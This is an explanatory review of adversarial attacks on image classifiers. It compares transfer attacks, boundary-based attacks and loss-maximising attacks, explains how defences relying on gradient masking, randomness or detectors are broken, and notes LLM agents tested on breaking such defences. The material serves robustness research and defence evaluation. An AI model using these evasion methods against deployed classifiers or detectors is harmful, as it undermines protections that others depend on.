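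Katzir and Elovici answer both objections by arguing that transfer depends only on where the target's boundary lies relative to the original and altered images. This is true by definition, but it doesn't help predict which examples will transfer. Different models aren't guaranteed to have similar boundaries. Tramèr and colleagues built a variant of the handwritten-digit data on which adversarial examples failed to transfer between linear and quadratic models, although both kinds of model were vulnerable to direct attack.

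### Making loss-maximising attacks transfer

Most methods for improving transfer start from the basic iterative method and try to remove whatever is peculiar to the surrogate from its gradients. Momentum does this by adding up gradients over successive steps:

gₖ₊₁ = μgₖ + ∇L(xₖ, y)/‖∇L(xₖ, y)‖₁

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(gₖ₊₁))

With μ = 1, every past gradient counts equally. Suppose a pixel's scaled gradients over four steps are 3, −2, 3 and −2. The basic method moves the pixel up, down, up and down, so it ends where it started. With momentum, the running totals are 3, 1, 4 and 2, which are all positive, so the pixel moves up every time.

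The example also shows that two attacks with the same ε can produce perturbations of different sizes. With ten steps of 1.6/255 and a limit of 16/255, a pixel reaches the limit only if all ten steps go in the same direction. Momentum makes this more likely, so it tends to produce a larger l2 perturbation, and some of its benefit may come from the larger size. Size could also help FGSM, which moves every pixel by the full ε.

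Input transformations favour perturbation directions that still work when the image changes. The diverse inputs method randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient. Admix mixes in a small portion of an image from another class and averages the gradients over several such mixtures. The translation-invariant method smooths the gradient, which approximates averaging over shifted copies of the image. Variance tuning corrects each gradient using gradients from nearby points, without changing the image's content.

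*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, February 2026) benchmarks more than 100 transfer attacks. Its standard test uses a ResNet-50 to build adversarial examples from 1,000 ImageNet-style images, with an l-infinity limit of 16/255. The published averages include the ResNet-50, which nearly all the attacks fool almost every time. The table here excludes it and gives average success rates on three other convolutional networks, four transformers and five defences.

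| Attack | Convolutional networks | Transformers | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 45.2% | 16.0% | 28.9% |
| Basic iterative method | 29.3% | 12.3% | 24.6% |
| Momentum | 49.6% | 22.8% | 31.5% |
| Momentum with diverse inputs | 64.8% | 40.5% | 38.1% |
| Momentum with variance tuning | 65.0% | 46.7% | 40.8% |
| Momentum with Admix | 75.1% | 50.6% | 41.7% |
| MEF | 93.6% | 81.6% | 60.3% |
| OPS | 98.7% | 94.8% | 82.0% |

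MEF looks for a region where the loss is high everywhere, so that the example still works if the target model's loss has a slightly different shape. OPS averages gradients over many combinations of image transformations and random perturbations. Its results are far better than those of the older attacks, but the comparison doesn't give every attack the same amount of computation. Wang and colleagues warn that many recent attacks transfer better because they compute more gradients per step, and they ask researchers to report how much computation their attacks use.

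The success rates in the defence column overstate how well weak attacks work. Wang and colleagues count every misclassified image as a success, including any that the model would get wrong without an attack. The adversarially trained model misclassified 39.7% of images under the basic iterative method and 40.6% when momentum was added. Such similar rates suggest that most of these errors had little to do with the perturbation. MEF raised the rate only to 47.6% and OPS to 60.9%.

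Ensembles combine several surrogates. In the version by Liu and colleagues, the attacker averages the surrogates' predicted probabilities and attacks the average. If the surrogates' errors differ, averaging cancels some of them. Suppose that each of k surrogates has a gradient of the same length, with cosine c to the target's gradient and to each other's. The cosine between their average and the target's gradient is

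c√k/√(1 + (k − 1)c)

For four surrogates and c = 0.02, this is 0.039, so a perturbation would need to be only about half as long to transfer. In the benchmark, replacing ResNet-50 with an ensemble of four convolutional networks raised the momentum attack's success rate from 22.8% to 54.4% on transformers and from 31.5% to 50.4% on defences.

Wang and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that methods which adjust the ensemble's weights or regularise its gradients outperform simple averaging. Simple averaging had an overall success rate of 66.8%. Of the four more elaborate methods they cite, one reached 67.1% and the others scored between 59.7% and 66.2%. The best ensemble attack sampled many variants of one surrogate and reached 74.1%.

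### Taking gradients at the boundary

Zeng and colleagues' boundary-fitting attack uses the surrogate's decision boundary to choose a direction and a fixed budget to set the size. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Add random noise to the current image, with a standard deviation of 20 on the 0–255 scale.
2. If the surrogate no longer gives the original label, multiply the noise by 0.6 until it does, up to five times.
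3. Compute the gradient of cross-entropy at the resulting point.
4. Repeat this for 20 random directions, average the gradients, and take a sign step of 1.6.

The cross-entropy gradient at such points gives information about the boundary's orientation. If the correct class and one wrong class i each have probability 1/2, the gradient is ½(∇fᵢ − ∇f_y), which is perpendicular to the boundary between them. The attack's choice of direction is therefore geometry-based, although it doesn't project onto the boundary as DeepFool does. Its boundary points are approximate. When the noise has to shrink and the search succeeds, the final point lies between 60% and 100% of the way to the boundary.

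The idea is based on a measurement of gradient alignment. The average cosine between the gradients of Inception-v3 and Inception-v4 was 0.016 at the original image, 0.018 at one boundary point and 0.023 with 20 boundary points averaged. If the errors at the 20 points had been independent, averaging them would have raised the cosine more than fourfold. The small gain suggests that gradients from one surrogate share most of their errors, which would help explain why using several surrogates works so well.

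Zeng and colleagues also compared the attacks' directions separately from the size of their perturbations. They took the first sign step of each attack on Inception-v3 and measured how far an image had to move in that direction before another model's label changed. A sign step changes every value by the same amount, so perturbations with the same l-infinity size also have the same l2 length, apart from clipping. The table gives average l-infinity distances on the 0–255 scale, and the last column shows results for a network trained on adversarial examples from other models.

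| Direction | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-152 | Defended network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss gradient at the image | 39.6 | 40.2 | 35.7 | 54.7 |
| Translation-invariant | 32.4 | 33.9 | 30.8 | 43.4 |
| Admix | 25.5 | 25.6 | 25.2 | 47.3 |
| Boundary fitting | 21.2 | 19.2 | 21.8 | 41.6 |

The boundary-based direction needed the shortest perturbation for every target model. Boundary fitting used 20 gradients and the plain loss gradient used only one, so averaging alone may explain part of the difference. Still, of these experiments, this one comes closest to comparing loss-based and boundary-based directions at equal perturbation size. It provides little evidence about DeepFool or FAB, which use the boundary differently. A direct test would lengthen their perturbations to match PGD's and compare how often each attack transfers.

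All the full attacks had an l-infinity limit of 16/255. With momentum and Inception-v3 as the surrogate, boundary fitting fooled five other ordinary networks 86.2% of the time on average. Variance tuning also sampled 20 nearby points per step but succeeded only 68.0% of the time, so the number of gradients can't explain the whole gain. However, boundary fitting needs extra forward passes to find its points, and perturbations with the same l-infinity limit can differ in l2 size after ten steps.

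Zeng and colleagues report average gains of 5.6 percentage points on ordinary convolutional networks and 14.9 points on defended ones. The 5.6-point gain appears to be the average lead over the best competing attack on each of four surrogates, and it includes results on the surrogates themselves. Without those results, the lead is about 6.5 points.

The 14.9-point lead is less representative because it comes from Inception-v3 alone. With that surrogate, boundary fitting combined with other transfer methods averaged 62.8% success across eleven defences, while a similar combination with Admix averaged 47.9%. On the other three surrogates, the lead was 13.0, 8.8 and 9.2 points. From Inception-v3, the boundary-fitting combination fooled eight of the defences at least 78% of the time, but it fooled the three that clean up the network's internal features only about 10% of the time.

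It is unclear how much of the benefit depends on reaching the boundary. Five networks tested by Liu and colleagues still classified 78% to 90% of images correctly under noise with a standard deviation of 20. On networks like these, many of the attack's random points would stop short of the boundary, at least in the first iteration. The attack would then average gradients at noisy images, as Wu and colleagues had already proposed. Zeng and colleagues' measurements suggest, however, that noise of this size usually crosses the boundary of Inception-v3. Comparing averages of the same number of gradients at equally distant points on and off the boundary would settle the question. Wang and colleagues' benchmark doesn't include boundary fitting, and the "BFA" in its results is an unrelated attack on a network's internal features.

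### Choosing a better surrogate

Changing the surrogate can help as much as changing the attack. One method in the benchmark, DRA, fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients follow the distribution of the data more closely. Examples from its ResNet-50 fooled the five defences 82.3% of the time on average, about the same as OPS. They also fooled the adversarially trained model 70.8% of the time, the highest rate for that model in the benchmark's untargeted tests.

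*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, December 2025) compared 36 convolutional networks and transformers and found that adversarially trained models produced more transferable perturbations than ordinary ones. This agrees with the finding by Demontis and colleagues that smoother models are better surrogates. A developer who releases a robust model may therefore give attackers a better tool for fooling other models.

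Targeted transfer has improved greatly since 2016. In Wang and colleagues' targeted tests, the best attack on ordinary networks was L2T, which learns which image transformations to combine. Using only ResNet-50 as a surrogate, it produced the intended label on 82.8% of attempts against three other convolutional networks and 73.7% against four transformers. OPS did much worse on ordinary networks, but it succeeded on 45.2% of attempts against the adversarially trained model, compared with 0.2% for L2T. Success on ordinary networks therefore doesn't reliably predict success on defended ones.

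## How each kind of attack copes with defences

Defences that rely on gradient masking can stop an attack without making the model harder to fool. Loss-maximising attacks and boundary projection both depend on gradients but use them differently, so a defence can block one and not the other.

### Rescaled logits

Multiplying every logit by a large constant can make the cross-entropy gradient vanish. In a two-class model with logits (2, 0), where the first class is correct, the wrong class has a probability of 1/(1 + e²) ≈ 0.12. The cross-entropy gradient is this probability times the difference between the two logit gradients. With logits ten times larger, the probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. With logits 100 times larger, it is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which the computer stores as zero because the smallest positive number in single precision is about 10⁻⁴⁵. The logit gradients also grow by a factor of 10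 or 100, but this is far too little to offset the fall in probability.

Rounding can harm the attack even at a factor of ten. The correct class then has a probability of 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹, which single precision rounds to 1. A program that computes the weight on each logit separately gets 2 × 10⁻⁹ for the wrong class and exactly 0 for the correct one, so the attack raises the wrong logit without lowering the correct one.

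Boundary projection avoids the problem. DeepFool's step is |g|w/‖w‖², where g is the gap between two logits and w is the gradient of that gap. Multiplying every logit by a positive number a turns g into ag and w into aw, so the step becomes

|ag| · aw/‖aw‖² = a²|g|w/(a²‖w‖²) = |g|w/‖w‖²

Rescaling the logits also doesn't change |g|/‖w‖, the distance DeepFool uses to choose a class. The rest of FAB depends only on the flat boundaries and on ratios of logit gaps, and Croce and Hein prove that the whole attack returns the same result after rescaling. Adding a constant to every logit has no effect either, since it changes neither g nor w.

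The DLR loss can give a loss-maximising attack the same protection, because a cancels out. The plain logit margin grows by a factor of a, but its gradient keeps the same direction, and a sign step depends only on that direction.

Croce and Hein tested this in 2020 on a CIFAR-10 network defended by a non-standard training loss. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) found that this defence tends to produce one logit near 0 and the rest near −200, the same gap as in the example with the factor of 100. With an l-infinity limit of 8/255, PGD on cross-entropy reduced robust accuracy only to 90.2%. After Croce and Hein divided the logits by a million, the same attack reduced it to 12.9%, or 2.5% with a larger step size. FAB reduced it to 0.3% without rescaling.

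Dividing the logits by a million makes the ten probabilities almost equal, so cross-entropy pushes the image towards all nine wrong classes at once. This may be why PGD still did slightly worse than FAB. In Tramèr and colleagues' tests, dividing the logits helped much less, lowering accuracy only from 24% to 18%. They then wrote a loss to suit the defence. The network labels an image by finding which of ten fixed vectors is nearest to the image's features, so they minimised the distance to each wrong class's vector in turn. This lowered accuracy to under 0.5%.

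On a different CIFAR-10 model with vanishing gradients, APGD reduced robust accuracy to 79.7% with cross-entropy and to 41.2% with a targeted version of the DLR loss, while FAB reduced it to 40.7%. Changing APGD's loss therefore removed almost all of FAB's advantage.

### Attacks redesigned for a defence

Rescaling alone does not overcome most gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke six completely and one partially. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 newer defences. The designers had tested nearly all of these against adaptive attacks, which are redesigned with knowledge of the particular defence, but they had often reused an attack built for a different defence.

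The table gives each defence's robust accuracy under its designers' own attacks and under stronger adaptive attacks, all with l-infinity limits. The first three rows come from Athalye and colleagues and the rest from Tramèr and colleagues.

| Defence | Dataset | Limit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
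| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 57% | Under 5% |
| Diverse ensemble | CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57% | 43.9% |

Nearly all of these attacks use gradient descent on a suitable loss. Tramèr and colleagues found that their attacks were consistently simpler than those the defences' designers had tried, and that no single attack would have broken every defence.

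### Defences without a usable derivative

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of on/off switches. With ten switches, a value of 0.66 turns on the first six. A tiny change to the pixel usually flips no switch, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the model's output, but replaced each switch with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient. They call this method backward pass differentiable approximation.

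The stand-in can be even simpler for a defence that cleans up an image and returns something close to the original. The attacker computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image and uses it as if the cleaning step did nothing. Athalye and colleagues attacked JPEG compression this way. The same method also worked on PixelDefend, which uses a generative network to replace each input with a more probable image nearby. PixelDefend has a derivative, but computing it requires backpropagating through a very long chain of network evaluations, where gradients vanish or explode.

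A boundary projection could use the same stand-ins, but it would need the size of their gradients to be right, while PGD's sign step needs only the signs to be right. DeepFool divides the real logit gap by the size of the stand-in's gradient, so if this gradient is a quarter of the size it should be, the step is four times too long. FAB could correct some of the error because it moves back towards the original image after each success, while DeepFool would return the overlong perturbation. Athalye and colleagues used their stand-ins only with PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack, so their results don't show how well boundary projection would work with them.

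Both kinds of attack fail if the stand-in gradient points in the wrong direction. Defense-GAN replaces each digit image with the closest one that a generative network can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generative network's own outputs. A perfect version of the defence would leave these unchanged, and the classifier would still mislabel them. The real version finds the closest image only approximately, so it altered the examples and often undid the attack. A second attack, which used a stand-in gradient, succeeded only 45% of the time.

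Thermometer encoding also shows how a masked gradient can make adversarial training less effective. The network in the table trained on examples from a weak attack and had 30% robust accuracy, while adversarial training without the encoding gave about 50%. Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims for ordinary adversarial training.

### Randomised defences

The random resizing and padding defence gives each image one of 12,528 combinations of size and position before the model classifies it. A gradient computed for one combination may be little use for another. Attackers can overcome this by averaging the gradient over many random draws at every step, a method called expectation over transformation. Athalye and colleagues used it to make the model give the wrong label they had chosen for every image, even when the same image had to fool the model ten times out of ten. They also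 attacked a defence that randomly switches off neurons, which its designers had tested with a single gradient step. They reduced its robust accuracy to 0% by averaging ten gradients at each step of a longer attack.

An attack on a defence that averages its outputs has to include that averaging in its own steps. Mixup inference, for example, blends each input with 15 other images and averages the logits. Its designers tested it by running PGD several times and averaging the finished adversarial examples, but averaging several failed attacks is unlikely to produce a successful one. Tramèr and colleagues instead included the blending and averaging in each of PGD's 50 steps. Accuracy under this attack was 43.9%, close to the 42.5% that the designers reported for the same network without the defence.

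Against a randomised model, a boundary projection would have to average both the logit gap and its gradient over random draws, which would give a flat approximation to the averaged model's boundary. Deciding where to stop is harder, because an image exactly on that boundary fools the model on only about half of the draws and has roughly a 1 in 1,024 chance of fooling it ten times out of ten. If the randomness moves the boundary by normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of s, an image 2s past the average boundary succeeds on 98% of draws. A minimum-norm attack on a randomised model therefore has to specify a success rate, and the smallest perturbation it finds depends on that rate.

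For this reason, Croce and Hein left FAB out of three of their nine tests on randomised defences. The other six tests covered three versions of one randomised CIFAR-10 classifier, each at two perturbation limits. At 8/255, these versions kept 63% to 66% robust accuracy against FAB, but only 7% to 12% against APGD with cross-entropy. Cross-entropy also beat DLR in all nine tests. Maximising cross-entropy keeps lowering the probability of the correct class after the label has changed, which is unnecessary against a fixed model but useful against a randomised one.

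Too much randomness in a defence is itself a weakness. Tramèr and colleagues found that one generative classifier misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the model got it wrong.

### Models with flat regions and jumps

In a network with k-winners-take-all, each layer keeps only its largest values (the top 10% in the version that Tramèr and colleagues attacked) and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept, so the output jumps. Between jumps the loss is nearly constant, and the gradient describes only the small flat region around the current point. When Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps, it seemed to find adversarial examples by chance.

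They succeeded by smoothing the loss. At each of 100 steps, they averaged the cross-entropy gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image. This takes about two million gradient computations per image, while AttackBench allows only 2,000 queries.

Boundary projection handles flat regions worse than PGD does. Suppose the wrong class trails by 5 and the gap closes by only 0.1 per unit of distance within the current region. The linear approximation then puts the boundary 50 units away, even if a jump in the scores changes the label after 0.2 units. On another network with this defence, FAB did not fool the model on any image, so robust accuracy stayed at the clean accuracy of 79.3%. APGD reduced it to 40.0% with cross-entropy and 32.3% with targeted DLR. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, reduced it to 20.4%. When Croce and Hein ran Square Attack with more queries and ten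 restarts on a subset of the images, robust accuracy was 8.0%.

FAB uses the gradient's size as well as its direction, because the distance to its linear approximation of the decision boundary depends on the logit gap divided by the gradient's size. Croce and Hein's explanation that FAB resists gradient masking because it uses only the gradient's direction is therefore not quite right. Rescaling the logits changes the gap and the gradient by the same factor, so the estimated distance stays the same, but a flat region shrinks the gradient without changing the gap, which increases the estimate.

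FAB can still do much better than PGD on other models with masked gradients. Croce and Hein used an l2 limit of 2 to attack a digit classifier that had trained only on l-infinity adversarial examples. Its robust accuracy was 57.8% after 100 restarts of PGD, 15.6% after a single start of FAB and 0.2% after 100 restarts of FAB. DeepFool left it at 91.6%, so boundary projection alone can't explain FAB's success. FAB's pull towards the original image, its backward steps and its restarts probably mattered more.

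Flat logits don't affect geometry-based attacks that use only predicted labels. HopSkipJump estimates the boundary's normal from these labels, so the model's gradients don't affect it, although a jagged boundary would make the estimate noisier. Tramèr and colleagues argue that label-only attacks can match gradient-based ones if run until they stop improving. FAB's weakness on k-winners-take-all therefore comes from its use of gradients rather than its focus on the boundary.

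### Recognising a masked gradient

Athalye and colleagues list several results that suggest a masked gradient:

- A single-step attack beats an iterated one.
- An attack without gradients beats one that uses them.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
- A much larger limit hardly raises the success rate, or some images survive with no limit at all.

The defence based on error-correcting codes failed the last of these checks. It combines several networks that each answer a yes-or-no question, and its designers reported nearly 40% accuracy at an l-infinity limit of 0.5. At that limit an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so a ten-class model can't score much above 10% on a balanced test set. Accuracy should have fallen much further than it did, though the designers thought the fall at large limits showed that the gradients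 were sound.

Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to a sequence of logarithms and exponentials that made the gradient numerically unstable. They removed the unnecessary operations and used the logit margin as the loss, which brought accuracy below 20% at a perturbation bound of 0.031. They then brought it below 5% by targeting each wrong class separately, restarting five times and checking the label after every step.

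A minimum-norm attack includes the no-limit check, because if it finds no adversarial example for an image, the search must have failed. FAB's complete failure on k-winners-take-all greatly overstated the model's robustness, but it also clearly showed that the attack didn't suit the model.

Some failed evaluations need only a better search. The diverse ensemble in the table consists of several networks trained to disagree about the wrong classes, and its designers had run PGD for ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues lowered its accuracy in stages:

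| Change to the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Designers' settings | 48% |
| Steps three times larger | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| Brendel and Bethge's attack added | 5% |
| Brendel and Bethge's attack repeated | 0% |

Brendel and Bethge's geometry-based attack starts from a heavily altered image that the model misclassifies and uses gradients to follow the decision boundary back towards the original. In this case it found adversarial examples that PGD had missed, although PGD supplied its starting points. Tramèr and colleagues did not report whether further PGD restarts would have found the same errors. Still, their advice to combine attacks that search in different ways seems sound, because the defence's designers had used three attacks closely related to PGD and all three had the same weakness.

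### Detectors

Some defences add a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, so the attacker has to change the label without setting off the detector. Tramèr and colleagues attacked one that adds random noise to the input and measures how far the predicted class's lead over another class falls. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Input | Lead in logits | Average lead with noise | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
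| Ordinary image | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Minimal perturbation | 0.1 | −4 | 4.1 |
| High-confidence perturbation | 30 | 12 | 18 |

A detector that rejects an image if noise reduces the predicted class's lead by more than 2 catches both the minimal perturbation and the PGD example. The minimal perturbation ends close to the boundary, where noise easily changes the label back. PGD gives the wrong class a much larger lead than the top class has on an ordinary image. Averaging PGD's gradients over the noise makes this lead more stable but still abnormally large, and the detector's designers found that this attack rarely succeeded.

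Tramèr and colleagues instead chose an unaltered image from another class and used PGD to minimise the squared distance between its logits and those of the image under attack. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, the detector's designers had reported catching 71.4% of adversarial examples. The basic detector caught 17% of the examples made this way, and none when the attack also averaged over the noise. A similar attack, which matched the internal features of an image from another class, fooled both a generative classifier and its detector on every CIFAR-10 image.

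A boundary projection would have to deal with two surfaces, the decision boundary and the surface where the detector's score reaches its threshold. The smallest useful perturbation ends at the nearest point that is both misclassified and undetected. Lengthening an ordinary minimal perturbation might be enough to evade the detector, since this would usually increase the wrong class's lead, but the perturbed input could still respond unusually to noise. Tramèr and colleagues expect logit matching to fail if the classifier is adversarially trained, because small perturbations then can't easily reproduce the logits of another class.

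Detectors don't always catch high-confidence adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues studied a detector based on the distances between an input and its neighbours, and found that it missed such examples even when the attacker ignored the detector. An attacker therefore has to know which detector is in use before deciding how far past the decision boundary to push an input.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences that needs no tuning. It has four parts:

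- **APGD with cross-entropy:** one run.
- **APGD with a targeted DLR loss:** nine runs, each aimed at one of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
- **FAB:** nine runs, aimed at the same classes.
- **Square Attack:** one run of 5,000 queries.

Each run of APGD or FAB has 100 iterations. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks in the test fail on it. Such an image takes about 9,700 queries, roughly half of them in Square Attack.

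Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. On the 49 models without random components, it found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in every case but one, where its figure was 0.03 points higher than that of a paper that had used 180 restarts of PGD. Robust accuracy was more than 10 points below the reported figure for 13 models, and more than 30 points below for eight of them. All 13 were l-infinity defences, and none of the six l2 defences dropped by more than 7 points. On randomised defences, robust accuracy was more than 10 points below the reported figure in seven of nine tests.

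Targeted APGD was the strongest of the four attacks. By itself it would have lowered the reported accuracy of 45 of the 49 models, compared with 39 for FAB, 21 for APGD with cross-entropy and 17 for Square Attack. It was also the most dependable, as the robust accuracy it measured was never more than 12 points above that of the best single attack. The largest gap was 59 points for FAB and 89 for APGD with cross-entropy.

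### What FAB added

FAB left lower robust accuracy than both APGD attacks on 5 of the 49 models. It beat the better of the two by 0.4 to 2.4 percentage points, so it must have fooled the model on at least that share of images where the better APGD attack failed. The other APGD attack may have succeeded on some of these images, but Croce and Hein's tables don't show which images each attack succeeded on.

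The tables give an upper limit on how much FAB added to APGD. Any image on which FAB fooled the model and both APGD attacks failed adds to the gap between the better APGD attack's robust accuracy and AutoAttack's. That gap was at most 0.1 points on 27 of the 49 models, so FAB added almost nothing on those. On the five models where FAB was ahead, the gap ranged from 0.9 to 4.3 points. Some other models had larger gaps, but Square Attack alone came close to AutoAttack's result on those.

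Four of the five models where FAB led were among the 13 that lost more than 10 points. On each of the 12 most robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, however, FAB was 0.3 to 0.6 points weaker than targeted APGD. The two kinds of attack give nearly the same results when a model's gradients are sound. Running a second kind is most useful when a defence's original evaluation was poor, which is hard to know in advance.

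### Standard tests and automated attacks

A fixed set of attacks can replace a good deal of manual work, but a high score shows only that those attacks failed, not that the defence is robust. AutoAttack left 18.5% robust accuracy on the k-winners-take-all network, while Square Attack alone left 8.0% with a larger budget. AutoAttack did reduce robust accuracy to 0% on two other defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke, the network with unusually large logit gaps and the diverse ensemble, though it used twice the perturbation limit on the ensemble.

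AutoAttack also cannot test defences that its four attacks weren't designed for. It has no differentiable substitute for a step without a derivative, so it may have to rely on Square Attack against a defence that contains one. It does nothing to avoid a detector, so its score doesn't show whether an attacker could. Because the attacks are public and never change, a designer can keep adjusting a defence until it scores well, without making it harder to fool with other attacks.

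Recent work on standard tests improves the choice of attacks but does not solve this problem. In 2025, Cinà and colleagues presented AttackBench as a leaderboard that grows over time. Earlier results remain valid, so adding an attack means running only that attack and recalculating the scores. This makes it easier to keep up with new attacks, but the ranking still reflects how attacks perform on the models already in the collection. The combinations that Scionis and colleagues published in 2026 have the same limitation.

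Automating adaptive attacks would require a system that can read a defence's code, work out why ordinary attacks fail and write a better one. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether large language models could do this without help. One agent broke 75% of the defences written as exercises but 13% of those from real research. A stronger language model broke more of the real defences (21%) but fewer of the exercises (54%), so success on the exercises did not reliably predict success on real code.

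The agents in this benchmark broke some real defences by themselves, so Tramèr and colleagues' 2020 conclusion that adaptive attacks "*cannot* be automated" now looks too strong. Language models have improved greatly since these results appeared in March 2025, so the success rates are better read as an early baseline than as a measure of what current models can do.

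## Why research has concentrated on loss-maximising attacks

Researchers mostly use loss-maximising attacks to test or train image classifiers, but they have designed a wider range of attacks, and most label-only attacks are geometric. They explain this use by PGD's role in adversarial training and by the fact that PGD is simple and needs little compute. Other explanations are plausible, but they are inferences.

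### How concentrated the research is

Most of the evidence about which attacks researchers use comes from passing remarks. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as "arguably the most widely used" first-order attack (one that relies only on gradients), and Petrov and Kwiatkowska call it the gold standard. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) instead ranks FGSM first among evaluation methods. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) calls PGD the standard reference attack for l-infinity and lists DeepFool among "other notable attacks". Jha's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) omits DeepFool from a short list of common white-box attacks.

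These remarks aren't based on counts of papers or citations, and they differ on which attack comes first. This doesn't affect the premise, because FGSM and PGD both maximise a loss. DeepFool is also still in use. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) lists it as one of four popular attacks, with FGSM, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's.

In 2020, Araujo and colleagues made the stronger claim that most attacks solve a loss-maximisation problem. This claim is imprecise, because their examples include Carlini and Wagner's attack, which they class elsewhere in the paper as minimising the perturbation.

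AttackBench, by Cinà and colleagues, gives a rough count of attack designs. It lists 22, counting three versions of APGD separately. Only seven have a fixed perturbation budget, while the other 15 search for the smallest perturbation. The list may lean towards these minimum-norm attacks, because members of the AttackBench team helped to design four of them (DDN, ALMA, FMN and sigma-zero). Without those four, minimum-norm attacks would still outnumber fixed-budget attacks by 11 to seven.

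Geometry-based attacks are therefore rare only under a narrow definition. Attacks that search for the shortest way across the boundary outnumber the fixed-budget attacks on this list by two to one, but only four clearly compute their steps from an estimate of the boundary: DeepFool, its sparse variant SparseFool, FAB, and Brendel and Bethge's attack.

Research on transfer attacks concentrates on loss maximisation. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, includes 29 transfer attacks besides the basic iterative method, and many of them, such as the momentum attack, modify that method's gradient steps. Label-only research favours geometry-based attacks, because an attacker without scores cannot measure the loss. Many label-only attacks estimate the normal to the decision boundary, and even the random searches described in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based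 Adversarial Attacks*, such as the Boundary Attack and SurFree, use the boundary.

Research on adversarial attacks against neural networks began with minimal perturbations, not loss maximisation. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) traces attacks on machine learning back to 2004, when researchers altered spam emails to get them past linear filters. About ten years later, Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" and searched for the smallest change that gives an image a chosen wrong label. Serban and colleagues describe this definition as widely adopted. The usual practice later shifted towards fixed perturbation budgets.

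### Adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum

The best-documented explanation is adversarial training. Its standard formula, from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), is:

minimise over θ: E[ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and E for the average over the training data. The inner maximum is the fixed-budget problem. Each training step runs an attack on a batch of images to approximate this maximum, then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered images.

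The method works because, when the attack finds the worst perturbation and there is only one, a small change in θ changes the maximum loss by almost the same amount as it changes the loss at that perturbation. The training step can therefore treat the perturbation as fixed. If the attack stops short of the maximum, lowering the loss at the perturbation it found may not lower the worst-case loss.

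Several researchers connect this formula to PGD's popularity. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* states that PGD became the standard test of defences because of the argument that it finds the worst case within this framework. *Auto-ART* (2026) also credits the 2017 paper with setting the usual l-infinity limit for CIFAR-10, 8/255. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) defines an adversarial attack as a search for the perturbation that maximises the adversarial-training loss, a definition that DeepFool would hardly meet.

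### Training on the smallest perturbation

The formula explains why PGD suits adversarial training, but training can also increase the distance to the boundary directly. Ding and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as max-margin training. Let g be the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, and let δ* be the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary, so that g(x + δ*) = 0. Where the boundary is smooth, the distance d = ‖δ*‖ₚ changes with the parameters at the rate

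∇_θ d = −∇_θ g(x + δ*) / ‖∇ₓg(x + δ*)‖_q

Lowering the wrong class's lead, g, at the nearest boundary point therefore moves the boundary away from the image. In the linear example, with score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, the input (3, 4) is at an l2 distance of 4 from the boundary. Changing the constant from −5 to −4 lowers g by 1 everywhere. The gradient's length is 5, so by the formula the distance should grow by 1/5. The new score is 21, which gives a distance of 21/5 = 4.2, as expected. This kind of training requires solving the minimum-norm problem but not maximising the loss.

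Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested their faster version of AutoAttack on six networks, one of which was trained with max-margin training. That network classified 88.0% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly and tied for third in robust accuracy under the original AutoAttack, although the six networks differed in many ways besides the attack used in training.

Maximum-margin regularisation is a separate method that combines adversarial training with a term rewarding large margins. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, tested it on small CIFAR-10 networks. At an l-infinity limit of 8/255, robust accuracy was 8% with adversarial training alone and 16% with the combination. At 1/255, adversarial training alone was slightly better, with 62% against 58%.

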